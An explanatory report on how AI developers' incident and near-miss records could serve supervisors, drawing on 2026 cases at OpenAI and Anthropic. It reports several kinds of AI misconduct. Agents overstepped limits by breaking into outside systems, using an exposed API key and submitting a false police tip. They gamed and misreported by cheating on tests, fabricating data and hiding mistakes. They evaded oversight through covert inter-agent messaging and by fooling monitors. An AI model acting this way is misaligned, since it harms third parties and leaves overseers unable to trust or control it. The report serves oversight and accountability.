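# Internal incident and near-miss records at AI developers as evidence for supervisors

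## What incident and near-miss records are, and what they can tell a supervisor

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Like airlines, banks and nuclear plants, they keep internal records of things that went wrong, such as a model acting outside its instructions, a security lapse, or a test that staff set up badly. Here, an incident is a failure of a system, control or procedure, whether or not anyone outside the company was harmed. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not.

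A supervisor is a public body with continuing responsibility for overseeing a firm, as a banking regulator oversees a bank, and an inspector is a person the supervisor sends. No US body yet does this job in full for AI. The closest is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it had no permanent head in early November 2026 and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A body of that size could hardly monitor the developers' work itself, so it would have to rely on the records the firms already keep.

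Some of these records are generated automatically, such as network logs, alerts from monitoring software and transcripts of an AI agent's actions (an agent is an AI system that acts on its own through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages). A written report, by contrast, exists only if someone chooses to make it. Under OpenAI's disclosure framework of September 2026, as described in Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, any employee may flag a case in which a model departed from its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Investigators then work out what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. People make choices at each step, and fear that an outsider will read the report could distort any of those choices.

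The transcript of an interaction exists whether or not an employee chooses to report it. OpenAI says the automated monitor on its internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others, according to IT Brief UK. This is the company's claim about its own tool, and someone still has to read an alert and decide whether it matters. But if the claim is roughly right, much of the evidence at an AI developer would exist even if employees reported nothing.

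### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

Official US terms for these events date from October 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and CISA, which coordinates the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, issued voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI" because an executive order requires it.

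NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have set those limits to define the task or to allow humans to oversee it. An incident need not affect anyone outside the developer. A control near-miss is an occurrence that stopped short of an incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Suppose an agent tries to reach a forbidden server, and a network rule that staff added only the day before blocks it. The record of the blocked attempt shows how close the agent came to succeeding. According to National Law Review, the agencies therefore want developers to keep records of rejected actions and tool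 calls, as far as an investigation needs them.

The definition lets whoever keeps the log judge what is "significant". "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If hidden text in a web page tricks an agent into leaking a file (a prompt injection), the agencies count the leak as instructed, and so not primarily as a control incident. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, calls this a blind spot. The criticism is fair from a supervisor's side, because an inspector who asked only for control incidents would never see the prompt injection, even if the same weak permissions had contributed to both kinds of incident.

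In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, while in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, it was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. An agent that makes unauthorised payments may cause a control incident without any break-in, and a thief who copies a model's weights causes a cybersecurity incident even if no agent did anything unauthorised. Reporting channels built for cyberattacks will therefore miss many control incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a similar split in its core guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended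 actions.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws the boundaries differently again, based on harm. A hazard is a flaw in a system, which becomes dangerous once the system interacts with the outside world. An event that could have caused harm but didn't is a near miss, one that did is a harm event, and both count as incidents. If an agent escapes its test environment, does nothing further and is caught, the escape is probably an incident under the agencies' definition but at most a near miss under Wei and Heim's. Two firms with identical histories could therefore truthfully report quite different numbers of incidents.

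### Three uses of a record

To establish what happened in a single event, a supervisor needs the transcripts, the logs, the agent's instructions and the state of the controls that day. Rerunning the event is a poor substitute because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, a difficulty that participants raised at a NIST workshop, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Outsiders can sometimes learn a fair amount without the developer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German software wiki and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. But an edit history shows what the agents posted, not their instructions or the conditions of their training.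 METR, a nonprofit that investigates such cases, proposes to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Even raw records can mislead a supervisor if the model wrote them. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* reports that, while OpenAI was training its model GPT-5.6 Sol, some copies of the model wrote working summaries that instructed their own continuations to hide mistakes. An inspector who relied on those summaries would be relying on the account of the model under investigation, so logs that the model could not alter are better evidence.

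Finding patterns across events takes a different sort of record, with less detail on each event but the same fields filled in the same way. CISA revised its cyber incident form in November 2026 for this reason. Organisations now describe what they saw in a common vocabulary, so that analysts can tell when attacks on different victims may be linked (Help Net Security, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*, 2026). The six cases that OpenAI published with its September framework hint at what such a comparison could reveal in AI. In one, agents in separate training runs left each other notes in an internal software repository. In another, agents that could not open each other's local files passed a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting site. Together with the wiki, these cases suggest that agents cut off from one another tend to find a way to communicate,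 which is more serious than the local, separately fixable fault that each case looks like on its own. A supervisor with records from every developer could check how widely this happens, which no developer can do because it cannot see its competitors' records.

The remaining use is to judge whether the firm notices its failures, passes them to people with the authority to act, and corrects them. For this, the dates matter more than the account of what happened. One of OpenAI's six cases happened on 18 July 2026 and was discovered on 9 August, so the detection lag (the time between an event and the developer's discovery of it) was 22 days. In another case it was ten days. The Mitiga executive cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic said went undetected for 72 days. He also cites the 84 days between a breach in Australia and OpenAI's notice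 to that country, but this is a notice lag, which can be long even if the firm discovers the event immediately. A record with the dates of event, discovery, escalation and repair would let an inspector distinguish a firm that fails to detect incidents from one that detects them but doesn't report them, and see whether a repaired fault came back.

Near misses are especially useful for finding out how a firm handles warnings. They should be more common than serious incidents, so an inspector does not have to wait for a serious incident to learn this.

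### Why the number of entries misleads

It is tempting to skip all this and count. The trouble is that a log holds only the events that somebody detected and then reported:

entries = events × share detected × share of detected events reported

If a developer has 200 events in a year and detects half of them, and its staff report 60% of the detected events, the log has 60 entries. The other rows change one or two of these inputs.

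| What changes | Events | Detected | Reported | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 50% | 60% | 60 |
| Staff report less | 200 | 50% | 40% | 40 |
| Monitoring improves | 200 | 80% | 60% | 96 |
| Monitoring improves and events fall | 125 | 80% | 60% | 60 |

When staff report less, the log shrinks by a third and the firm looks safer, though its models haven't changed. When the firm buys better monitoring, the log grows by 60% and the firm looks worse. In the last row, the firm has cut its events by more than a third and improved its monitoring, but its log is no shorter. A supervisor that rewarded short logs would therefore give firms a reason to stop looking for events.

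The published figures on AI have the same defect. OpenAI warned that its six cases do not reflect how often its models misbehave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and puts the number at over 80 by his own tally, but neither number is a rate.

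Dividing by the amount of activity helps with part of the problem. OpenAI detected concealment in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% while training the later GPT-6 Astra. A change in the number of summaries cannot by itself explain this eightfold drop, but the monitor could be missing more of the newer model's concealment. A supervisor would need an estimate of the share of concealing summaries the monitor detects to distinguish this from a real decline.

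Such estimates are possible where two sources record the same events separately. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft which estimated that 91% of them reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems, where air traffic staff and others also file. The equivalent at an AI developer would be the share of staff-reported events that the monitor also caught. If the two sources were independent, that share would estimate the monitor's detection rate over all events, and OpenAI's claim that its monitor caught everything staff reported would imply a rate near 100%. They are probably not independent, because staff and monitors both tend to notice blatant cases, and the comparison omits subtle events that both miss. The true rate is therefore likely to be lower, but the records can't show by how much.

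### Degrees of access

"Access to records" can mean anything from a phone call to a subpoena. In rising order:

1. Notice of serious events. The firm tells the supervisor when something crosses a threshold, under a legal duty or by choice. The supervisor learns of single cases, and the firm applies the threshold.
2. Periodic summaries: totals and trends that the firm compiles. On their own these are the raw counts of the table above.
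3. De-identified reports. The supervisor gets the text of individual reports without the names of staff, and sometimes without the name of the firm. That is enough for finding patterns, but if the firm's name is missing the supervisor cannot judge the firm.
4. Reading on site. An inspector opens the firm's own log on its premises and picks what to read. This is the first step at which the supervisor can compare what the firm passed on with what it kept.
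5. Taking copies. The supervisor can now run its own analysis and come back to a record years later, and it also holds files that litigants or journalists may try to obtain.
6. Use in enforcement, where a record may support a fine or an order.

The order runs from least to most intrusive, and a supervisor need not follow it step by step. A use restriction, for instance, lets inspectors read or even copy a record but bars its use in penalties, lawsuits or publication. Private assessors at OpenAI already work under a similar restriction. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the terms, which let the research group Apollo Research study monitoring systems and flagged behaviours. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo can establish it independently.

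### The dispute over access

The case against letting inspectors read these records is that engineers would become less candid in writing them. An engineer who notes that she skipped a check is writing to colleagues who can fix the process. If someone with the power to fine her employer will also read the note, she has every reason to write less, write vaguely, or tell her colleagues in person instead. Near misses would be the first to go unrecorded, since nobody outside the firm will ask about an event with no victim. The damage would also be hard to see, because a firm that records fewer incidents looks safer. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems which aim both at learning and at holding firms to account are rare in practice, because a voluntary scheme for learning fails if the prospect of fines deters the people who would report. On this view, the supervisor gains access to records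 that no longer contain much useful information, and the firm loses information it needed to make its models safer.

Those who favour access answer that candid records protect only the firm if nobody outside it sees them. Their strongest example is the wiki case. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode, and that Reuters reported its leadership had known for weeks. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into either category. A supervisor that relies on notices hears only about the kinds of events someone foresaw when drafting the thresholds, and in a field this new the others may matter more. Outsiders whom a firm does admit can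 also depend on the firm for what they learn. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's assessors must involve the company before any substantive talk with employees it has not pre-approved, and that none of them can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI has written that decisions about AI development need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can ...".

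Both sides can be right about the facts. If access cuts reporting from 60% to 40% in the earlier example, the firm learns from 40 entries instead of 60, but the supervisor can read 40 when it might otherwise have received five or six notices of serious events. Whether that is a good trade depends on which 20 entries are missing, how much of their content survives in machine-made records, and what staff fear. The missing entries are presumably the most embarrassing, which may also be the most instructive. Only secrecy will keep staff reporting if they fear having their reports read at all, but if they fear punishment, the firm could let inspectors in while losing far fewer reports, provided there are limits on how the records can be used or a just culture that spares honest mistakes.

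## What AI developers say they record

OpenAI has published an outline of its incident procedure, so readers can trace how an event would move through it. Anthropic's practice can be seen mainly in its reports on particular incidents. Both companies are describing their own work, and a written procedure is weak evidence that staff follow it.

### From alert to outside report at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, outlines an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. In one event that OpenAI later made public, a model answering a routine question about earnings figures in a California county found an exposed API key (a credential that lets software use a service) and used it without permission. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made some up and presented them as data from the source.

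OpenAI lists several channels through which it could learn of an incident: automated monitoring, escalation by employees, feedback from users, notice from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. The first record is therefore whatever the channel produces, such as an alert, a report from an employee or a support ticket.

Under the plan, staff then triage the event by deciding whether it qualifies as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. The published outline doesn't give the severity levels or the job title of whoever assigns them, or specify whether staff keep a record of events they decide don't qualify. This last omission may be the largest gap for a supervisor, because near misses are most likely to drop out of the records at triage, and only a log of rejected events would show whether staff reject too many.

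A response team then contains the incident and establishes its root cause, scope and impact. For the API key, that would presumably mean checking whether the same thing had happened in other runs and whose service the model had entered. Longer-term repairs follow, and OpenAI says it "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to write up the lessons and deal with unfinished actions. The retrospective is therefore optional, although it would be an inspector's best evidence of whether anyone finished the repairs.

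Finally, OpenAI analyses whether a law or a voluntary commitment requires it to tell anyone. If so, it sends the authorities the relevant information from the investigation. They therefore get only part of the record, and none of it if OpenAI decides that the event is not reportable. In a reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, OpenAI said that its legal, communications and policy teams work closely with engineers and safety staff on incident response. People whose job includes limiting the company's liability may therefore be involved while the record is being written.

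### The misalignment framework of September 2026

Since 16 September 2026, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI has had a separate procedure for deciding whether to tell the public about cases of misalignment. Before then, it had often waited until it could report several cases together, or had added them to the system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model). According to ITPro, OpenAI called these disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

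OpenAI's reporting framework applies to training, testing, evaluation and deployment, according to The AZB's *OpenAI to Regularly Report AI Misbehavior in New Transparency Push*. Reports are to cover unauthorised actions, coordination between models, attempts to evade oversight, and failures that cast doubt on existing safety measures. An employee who flags a case can also ask for its publication. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether the case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, and ITPro adds that technical staff make the final decision on publication. Each published report includes what happened, any harm and how the misalignment was discovered.

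Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three publication tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case that needs little further work within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which may involve notifying third parties or a broader safety review, have no fixed timetable. The break-in at Hugging Face would have gone on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The public may therefore wait longest for the most serious cases, which makes the two deadlines less reassuring than they sound. There is a decent reason for the delay, since a hasty account of a complicated break-in could be wrong or expose the victim.

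The six cases that OpenAI published with the framework include the API key, GPT-5.6 Sol's concealing summaries, the notes in the software repository and the spreadsheet on the file-hosting site. The remaining two also involved unreleased models. One model wrote summaries to continue a long task and added unrelated instructions to them, such as "You are freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots." OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. The other model correctly identified which lakes exceeded 5,000,000 square metres but needed a source to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that, without telling the user.

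The lake case took place in October 2025, according to The Indian Express, and OpenAI discovered it about seven months later, on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI described all six cases as behaviour it had observed in the last six months, which fits the lake case only if it is dated by its discovery. A supervisor who asks for "incidents since April" should therefore specify whether that means the date of occurrence or the date of discovery.

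OpenAI then took another 114 days to publish the lake case. The new deadlines should shorten that wait, but they don't affect the earlier one, which was almost twice as long.

Which cases a developer publishes matters as much as when it publishes them. Financial Express quotes OpenAI as saying it publishes examples because they may help other developers anticipate problems, reveal weak safeguards or "challenge assumptions about model behaviour". A researcher would choose cases this way, reporting a new kind of misbehaviour but not the twentieth instance of a known kind. A supervisor might care more about the twentieth instance, because it suggests that the fix failed.

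OpenAI said it stayed silent about the German wiki episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The company also said that the six cases were not a comprehensive account of known or ongoing misalignment and did not reflect the full range of severity, so it presumably holds records of more. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on a way to report such incidents to the US government.

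### Anthropic's incident reports

Anthropic's fullest accounts of incidents began with a search of old test transcripts. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives almost every date an inspector would want. The company began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It notified the three organisations and Irregular, the firm that had built the test environments, on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. The response was quick, but the earliest incident dated from April. Neither of the two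 organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

According to the July report, Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines were connected to the internet, and the prompts wrongly told Claude that they were not. Anthropic lists measures that might have caught the mistake: checking every path to the internet beforehand, watching the logs in real time, and reading transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It says it approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", in which reviews look for causes rather than someone to blame.

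In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that superseded parts of that report and disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Its first search had relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts, which were discovered in August while the company was assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

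Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it had judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and reckless in pursuing its task. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements, and said it had done so partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. A supervisor should probably treat any report written within a week as provisional and ask for the later versions too.

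Less serious events followed on 9 October. They included exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms without authorisation and getting round restrictions on public data, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Anthropic did not name the organisations and said some had asked not to be named. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in one case Claude met an error in a university's analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run commands and finish its calculation. Another case arose outside any test, while an Anthropic researcher was using the model. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, but they are closer than the four break-ins to the everyday failures an inspector would hope to find in an internal log.

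Anthropic has promised a regular process for publishing such findings, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Outside testers also hold records of Claude's behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in its own tests. A supervisor could compare a tester's records with the developer's to check whether the developer had logged similar behaviour.

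### Security lapses

OpenAI handles security lapses under a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. Some of the underlying evidence is generated automatically. The governance framework mentions detailed logs of access to model weights and internal monitoring for unusual activity by staff and contractors.

Outsiders who find a flaw in OpenAI's systems report it through a separate process. The company's security team aims to acknowledge their reports within three business days, then checks whether the flaw is real and how severe it is. OpenAI's policy for cataloguing such flaws excludes problems of model behaviour, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and directs them to other channels. Under another OpenAI policy, a security program manager coordinates the disclosure of flaws the company finds in other people's software and keeps the records.

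This division makes sense for engineers, who need each problem to reach the right specialist, but it is awkward for an inspector. If an agent escapes a test through an unknown flaw in another company's product, its conduct could produce a misalignment file, the escape a cybersecurity file and the flaw a disclosure file. An inspector who asks for one file may not learn that the others exist unless all three share a reference number.

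The security reports that developers publish most regularly are about outsiders misusing their models. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had published a long series of reports on hostile groups that had used its models, describing the groups' tactics and the accounts OpenAI had banned. Anthropic had published similar reports. These help defenders but contain little about lapses in the developers' own security.

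### Process failures

A process failure is harder to spot than a break-in because there may be no victim and no strange behaviour to set off an alert. OpenAI disclosed one such failure in 2026, though the available account is secondhand. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a summary posted on the community site Skool, OpenAI had accidentally trained several released GPT-5 models in a way that its own policy rules out. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its work, the scoring had taken into account the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

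Developers read this reasoning to catch bad intentions. If a model loses points for writing that it plans to cheat, it may learn to cheat without saying so, and its reasoning then stops being useful as a warning. OpenAI said that it had found no clear evidence of harm. That is somewhat reassuring, but the feared harm is that such evidence becomes harder to see. To judge the case, a supervisor would need the training settings, the list of affected models, the date the error began and the name of the check that should have caught it, hardly any of which would appear in a log of model misbehaviour.

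Process failures also contribute to events that developers record in other categories. Nobody had verified the internet connection in Anthropic's tests, and the company's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a comparable failure of testing. OpenAI let some staff use a model built for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that the company's evaluations had not caught. The company paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

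A pause like that is a useful record because it delays the firm's work and leaves traces in schedules and computing logs. Anthropic's corrections also included pausing outside cyber evaluations and some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). An inspector could check when the work stopped, who allowed it to restart and on what evidence.

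### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The best comparison across companies is the Future of Life Institute's indicator on incident reporting from late 2025. The institute looked for a framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and recorded "No information found" for all five. The entries reflect only what the institute could find in public at the time, so the companies may have had internal procedures.

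Google published a report on how hostile groups misused its Gemini models. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This aim did not cover incidents with less capable models. Meta published quarterly reports on its social platforms but none on its frontier models. xAI stated a general aim of "public transparency" about its risk policies but did not say whether it would report misuse or misalignment.

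Four of the companies (all but xAI) belonged to an agreement under the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The institute found it unclear exactly how the agreement was used. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave more specific answers to the survey. It said it had a written emergency plan with a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and at least one live drill in the past 12 months.

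The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic were out of date within a year, so those for the other three may be too. The Indian Express names Meta among the companies that have since reported misalignment incidents, months after they happened.

### Totals, rates and near misses

Some of these publications contain numbers. The three incidents in Anthropic's July report involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This is not a reliable incident rate, because Anthropic chose those runs for their possible internet access and later learned that its search had missed some that did have access. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence that Astra behaves better, although OpenAI acknowledges that it may have behaved well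 because it could tell it was in a test. The comparison does not show supervisors how many incidents OpenAI had.

None of these figures is a count of near misses. Anthropic's July report gives the number of runs that broke into real systems, but not the number that reached the open internet and went no further. The second number would better show how often its safeguards were failing. The place to start looking for those runs would be the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's later scan picked out.

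## What case investigations found that routine records had missed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents that they had discovered days, weeks or months late. Each case can be used to test the developer's records by checking what the firm had on file before it knew about the incident.

All dates in the table are in 2026. The dates for the Hugging Face breach come from OpenAI's August technical report, and Anthropic provided the dates for its own break-ins. The dates for Australia's Medicare statistics portal come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, those for the German wiki mainly from a timeline on Simon Willison's weblog, and those for the false tip to the Philadelphia police from Mint.

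| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Affected party told | Public | Who found it | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June, probably the 18th | August | 10 September | By mid-October | OpenAI, in a retrospective review | 44 to 74 days |
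| German wiki (OpenAI) | 24 May to 2 July | Unknown, perhaps by 22 June | Unknown | 4 September | A wiki moderator, then outside researchers | Unknown |
| Three break-ins (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic, in a retrospective review | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | By September | September | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | About 6 to 8 months |
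| False tip to police (Anthropic) | Late July at the latest | By early October | Week of 5 October | 9 October | Anthropic | 72 days |

Two of the event dates are calculated by counting back. A Mitiga executive put the Medicare breach 84 days before OpenAI's notice, and Anthropic put the false tip 72 days before the company discovered it.

Judging by the companies' accounts, routine monitoring did not identify any of these incidents while they were happening. More often, companies started searching after someone else's disclosure. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and its announcement prompted Anthropic to search its transcripts. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in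 the review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's January break-in came to light only because staff were compiling material for METR. This is a modest argument for inspectors, since an outsider's request for records can lead a firm to find incidents before the outsider has read any of the records.

The table can't give a rate of incidents, or even a reliable average lag, because it includes only cases that somebody has discovered. If an agent entered a company's systems in June 2026 and nobody notices until 2027, the table is missing a case with a long lag. The typical lag is therefore probably longer than those in the table.

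The number of known cases also depends on how many people are looking. Fortune (2026) reported that within a week of the wiki report, independent researchers had identified several more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new cases.

### The warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

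OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem for weeks. Agents in its training and test environments get software packages from an internal server, and in May some began using it to leave each other notes. OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the server this way and also using internet access that the rules did not allow.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and noticed that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic made the server unavailable. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found signs that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and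 told the supplier about the flaw.

OpenAI had a rebuilt server running by 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". But the staff who responded to the 27 June alert had seen the board. Their knowledge hadn't reached the people who could have used it, so this was largely a failure of escalation. If a record of the alert had named who let the evaluation continue and why, an inspector could have seen the failure before the breach.

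On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI finally made the connection while following up an alert on 19 July about agents' activity in its own infrastructure. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face, but responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigation had found OpenAI's server name. Neither company had identified the attacker from its own records, but a supervisor able to read both sets might have made the match sooner.

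OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying this incident, so detecting an unfamiliar kind of behaviour would be a harder test.

### What an inspector would have found in the log

An inspector who read both companies' incident logs on 15 July would have found nothing at Anthropic about the four break-ins, although the transcripts of all seven runs involved were in storage. At OpenAI she would have found nothing about the Medicare portal, which an agent had entered in June, or about the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended two days earlier. She would presumably have found the security incident of 5 July, but perhaps only as a compromised server that staff had since rebuilt, with no mention that agents had been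 coordinating for weeks.

The wiki case is different because people at OpenAI may have known about it. On 2 June a moderator of the wiki noticed a flood of apparent spam and began to clean it up. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped on 22 June. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Nightingale researchers found the activity stopped after visits from people or entities linked to OpenAI's web addresses. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down.

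Nolan also reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the episode for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had learned of the episode. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. The next section covers whether the law required the report.

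If the employees' account is right, an inspector who could read internal records or talk to staff might have learned of the wiki well before the public did. But she would have learned nothing about the Medicare portal breach until August, because nobody had recognised it before then. To find it earlier, she would have needed the agents' transcripts and a way to search them.

Even automatic records can be incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both blocking and logging in Anthropic's safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests). From May 2025 to April 2026, it affected about 50,000 people who had access through the company's human feedback platforms. Staff could still review the transcripts, but the system recorded no flags for review. An inspector could not have told from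 the empty list whether the screening system had found nothing or wasn't running.

### How a retrospective review works

Developers store far more transcripts of tests and training runs than people could read. In a retrospective review, staff choose which transcripts to include and have software search them for simple signs of trouble, such as a public web address in a test that should have been offline. An AI model then reads the results and flags suspicious items for people to examine.

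OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face breach covered 50 petabytes of data, according to Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. He told reporters that AI flagged material and humans examined it. The volume of data doesn't indicate how many runs OpenAI searched, how many items humans examined or how many incidents the reviewers missed.

Anthropic has published more about the stages of its own review. Its second search covered roughly 3,400 times as many transcripts as the July search that missed the January break-in. It included everything from the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and logs of subagents that a model had delegated work to. The first scan passed about 1.9% of these transcripts to Claude.

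A model's own account can mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. It found that they would have missed the incident that concerned it most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, because the model's claims that it was in a simulation were persuasive to the monitor. The monitors caught the other incidents they were tested on, and Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

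Anthropic's wider scan found all four known break-ins again, which is weak evidence that it works. A scan with a 50% chance of missing each incident, independently of the others, would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic's staff also knew what these four looked like when they designed the scan.

Reviewers can also overlook an event because it isn't the kind they are searching for. Claude sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police during an automated test, when it filled in a web form claiming that it might have information about a homicide. According to Mint, Claude's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. The event involved no break-in, so a reviewer looking for intrusions could have read the transcript without flagging it.

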